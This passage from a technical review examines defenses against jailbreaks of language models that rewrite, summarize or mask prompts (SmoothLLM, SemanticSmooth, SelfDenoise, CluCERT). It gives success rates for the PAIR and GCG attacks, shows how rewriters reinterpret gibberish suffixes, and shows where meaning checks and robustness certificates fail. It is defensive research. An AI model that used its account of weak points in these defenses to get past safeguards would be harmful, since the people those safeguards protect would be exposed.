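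A good paraphrase preserves the meaning of a fluent attack, so the result is still an attack. PAIR succeeded on 74.7 percent of requests against Vicuna without a defense. When Ji and colleagues ran it directly against defended versions, it succeeded on 67.3 percent with paraphrasing, 48.7 percent with SmoothLLM's substitutions, 41.3 percent with summaries and 36.0 percent with the policy. Paraphrasing therefore did worse than character noise against this attack, even though it did better on every harmless task.

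Summaries probably work better because they can remove the story around a harmful request. In one PAIR prompt, the story was set in a world where crime is legal, and the summary kept the request but dropped that detail. Shortening also removed the section marks from the poem request.

GCG's gibberish suffixes raise a different problem, because a rewriter may try to make sense of them. Ji and colleagues examined 100 GCG prompts that Vicuna had paraphrased. Vicuna had dropped the suffix in 17 of them and turned it into a readable instruction in the other 83, for example to use a cheerful tone or to write in a programming language.

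Some of these readings may reflect a meaning the suffix already had for the model, even though people can't read it. In one case, the paraphrase asked for a humorous answer with mathematical concepts, and Vicuna's reply to the original gibberish had also promised humor and equations. People shown a reply and two paraphrases picked the paraphrase that came from the same prompt as the reply 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

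### Restoring the text before answering

Other defenses damage the prompt first and then have the model repair it. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents SelfDenoise, which masks random words in each copy of the prompt, has the model fill them in, and then has it answer the completed text. A vote over the answers follows, as usual.

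Their measure of success counts only replies in which the model recognizes a harmful request and refuses it. A reply that the prompt makes no sense does not count, so the measure separates refusal from confusion better than most attack success rates do. These are the shares of attacks that Vicuna refused:

| Attack | SmoothLLM, 5% | SmoothLLM, 30% | SelfDenoise, 5% | SelfDenoise, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
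| GCG | 86% | 24% | 92% | 100% |
| PAIR | 62% | 54% | 52% | 86% |
| PAIR, adapted to the defense | 42% | 50% | 64% | 68% |

At 5 percent noise, most of SmoothLLM's success against GCG came from real refusals. At 30 percent, refusals fell sharply because, according to the researchers, the model often responded that it did not understand. Filling in the words avoided this problem.

The percentages aren't equivalent, however, because SmoothLLM changes characters and SelfDenoise hides whole words. Changing 30 percent of characters leaves 17 percent of five-letter words intact, whereas hiding 30 percent of words leaves 70 percent of them intact. It is fairer to compare SmoothLLM at 5 percent with SelfDenoise at 30 percent, and SelfDenoise still does better against all three attacks.

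Filling in a masked word can also change the request. If the mask hides "name" in "What is a good name for a small grey cat?", the model might write "toy", and the completed question would still look normal. SelfDenoise deletes the masks instead of filling them once they cover more than 60 percent of the words, because that many guesses could change the meaning. The paper's only tests on harmless inputs involve classifying film reviews and news articles. The model Alpaca scored 89 percent on the reviews without a defense, 84 percent with masks and 90 percent with the words filled in, but a wrong guess about one word seldom changes whether a review is positive.

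The defense by Lin and colleagues avoids this risk for harmless requests, because the user gets an answer to the original prompt.

### What do checks of meaning measure?

SemanticSmooth asks the rewriter to keep the intent of the prompt but never checks whether it did. Its judge examines only the replies.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also checks the altered text itself. It shortens the input to its most important words, makes 1,000 versions by replacing words with synonyms, and uses BERT to turn each version into a vector. It discards versions whose vectors are too far from the original's, groups the rest by similarity and keeps the largest group. The model then classifies each version in that group, and a vote over the results decides the final label.

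This check measures how similar BERT's vectors for the texts are, which isn't quite the same as whether the texts mean the same thing. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that such similarity scores mainly reflect the topic and can miss a negation. For example, "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open" may have similar vectors because both are about the same shop.

A model can compare the two texts directly, but it may overlook small changes too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly" to "exactly", and asked four models to judge whether the meaning was the same. A second version kept the edited sentence, but a model reworded everything around it. The table shows how often each judge wrongly said the meaning was the same.

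| Judge | Only the qualifier changed | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The checklist told judges to look at negation, frequency, certainty and similar details. It helped a lot, but Kaliutau did not test whether it also led judges to reject good paraphrases. Without the checklist, judges were least reliable on passages that a model had thoroughly reworded, which is the kind of text a rewriting defense produces.

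Simple rules can catch some of the worst errors. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test that accepts a paraphrased mathematics problem only if it contains the same numbers as the original. This test would reject a paraphrase that changed 15 grams to 150, but not one that swapped two numbers.

The two checks, vector similarity and a model judge's verdict, also overlap. Their rank correlation was 0.57 in Tran's *perturber* (2026), so passing both is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than passing two independent tests would be.

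### What does rewriting cost?

Rewriting every copy doubles the number of calls to the model, not counting calls to the judge. When Ji and colleagues timed the defenses on Vicuna, rewriting more than doubled the running time.

| Defense | Calls to rewrite | Calls to answer | One GPU | Four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |
| A single paraphrase, no vote | 1 | 1 | 1.7 s | 0.3 s |
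| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 0 | 10 | 7.8 s | 0.6 s |
| SemanticSmooth, ten copies | 10 | 10 | 51.4 s | 3.4 s |

SemanticSmooth ran 15 times as fast on four GPUs as on one. That is more than the extra hardware can explain, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way. On either setup, it took more than five times as long as SmoothLLM. CluCERT takes its synonyms mainly from a dictionary, so producing the reworded versions takes little compute, but the model still has to classify hundreds of them for each input.

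### Does any guarantee survive?

SemanticSmooth comes with no guarantee, because nobody can calculate the probability of a particular paraphrase. SmoothLLM's formula works because the number of characters the noise will change is calculable.

SelfDenoise still has a certified guarantee against word replacements. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) explains that the proof treats repair and classification as a single step. As in RS-Del, two texts become identical when the noise removes every word that differs between them, so the proof holds even if the repairs are wrong.

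If a text has n words and s of them stay visible, the probability that the masks hide all d differing words is C(n − d, s) / C(n, s). As with deletion in RS-Del, certifying robustness to even one replaced word requires hiding at least half the text. The jailbreak tests hid at most 30 percent, so this argument gives no guarantee for their results.

Wang and colleagues report certificates that cover an average of 1.6 replaced words in film reviews, 3.5 in news articles and 1.2 in GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Grouping the versions by meaning added only about 0.1 words to each average. These averages are for words replaced in the shortened text, and changing the original could also change which words the shortening step keeps.

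The arithmetic result has the same problem as edit-distance certificates. As stated, the theorem covers replacing any word, including a number, so it would require the same answer for 16 eggs and 61 eggs. The proof assumes that each replacement depends only on the words that remain visible. But CluCERT chooses synonyms of the hidden word, so two texts with different hidden words produce different versions. The proof could at most cover swaps between words with the same synonyms.
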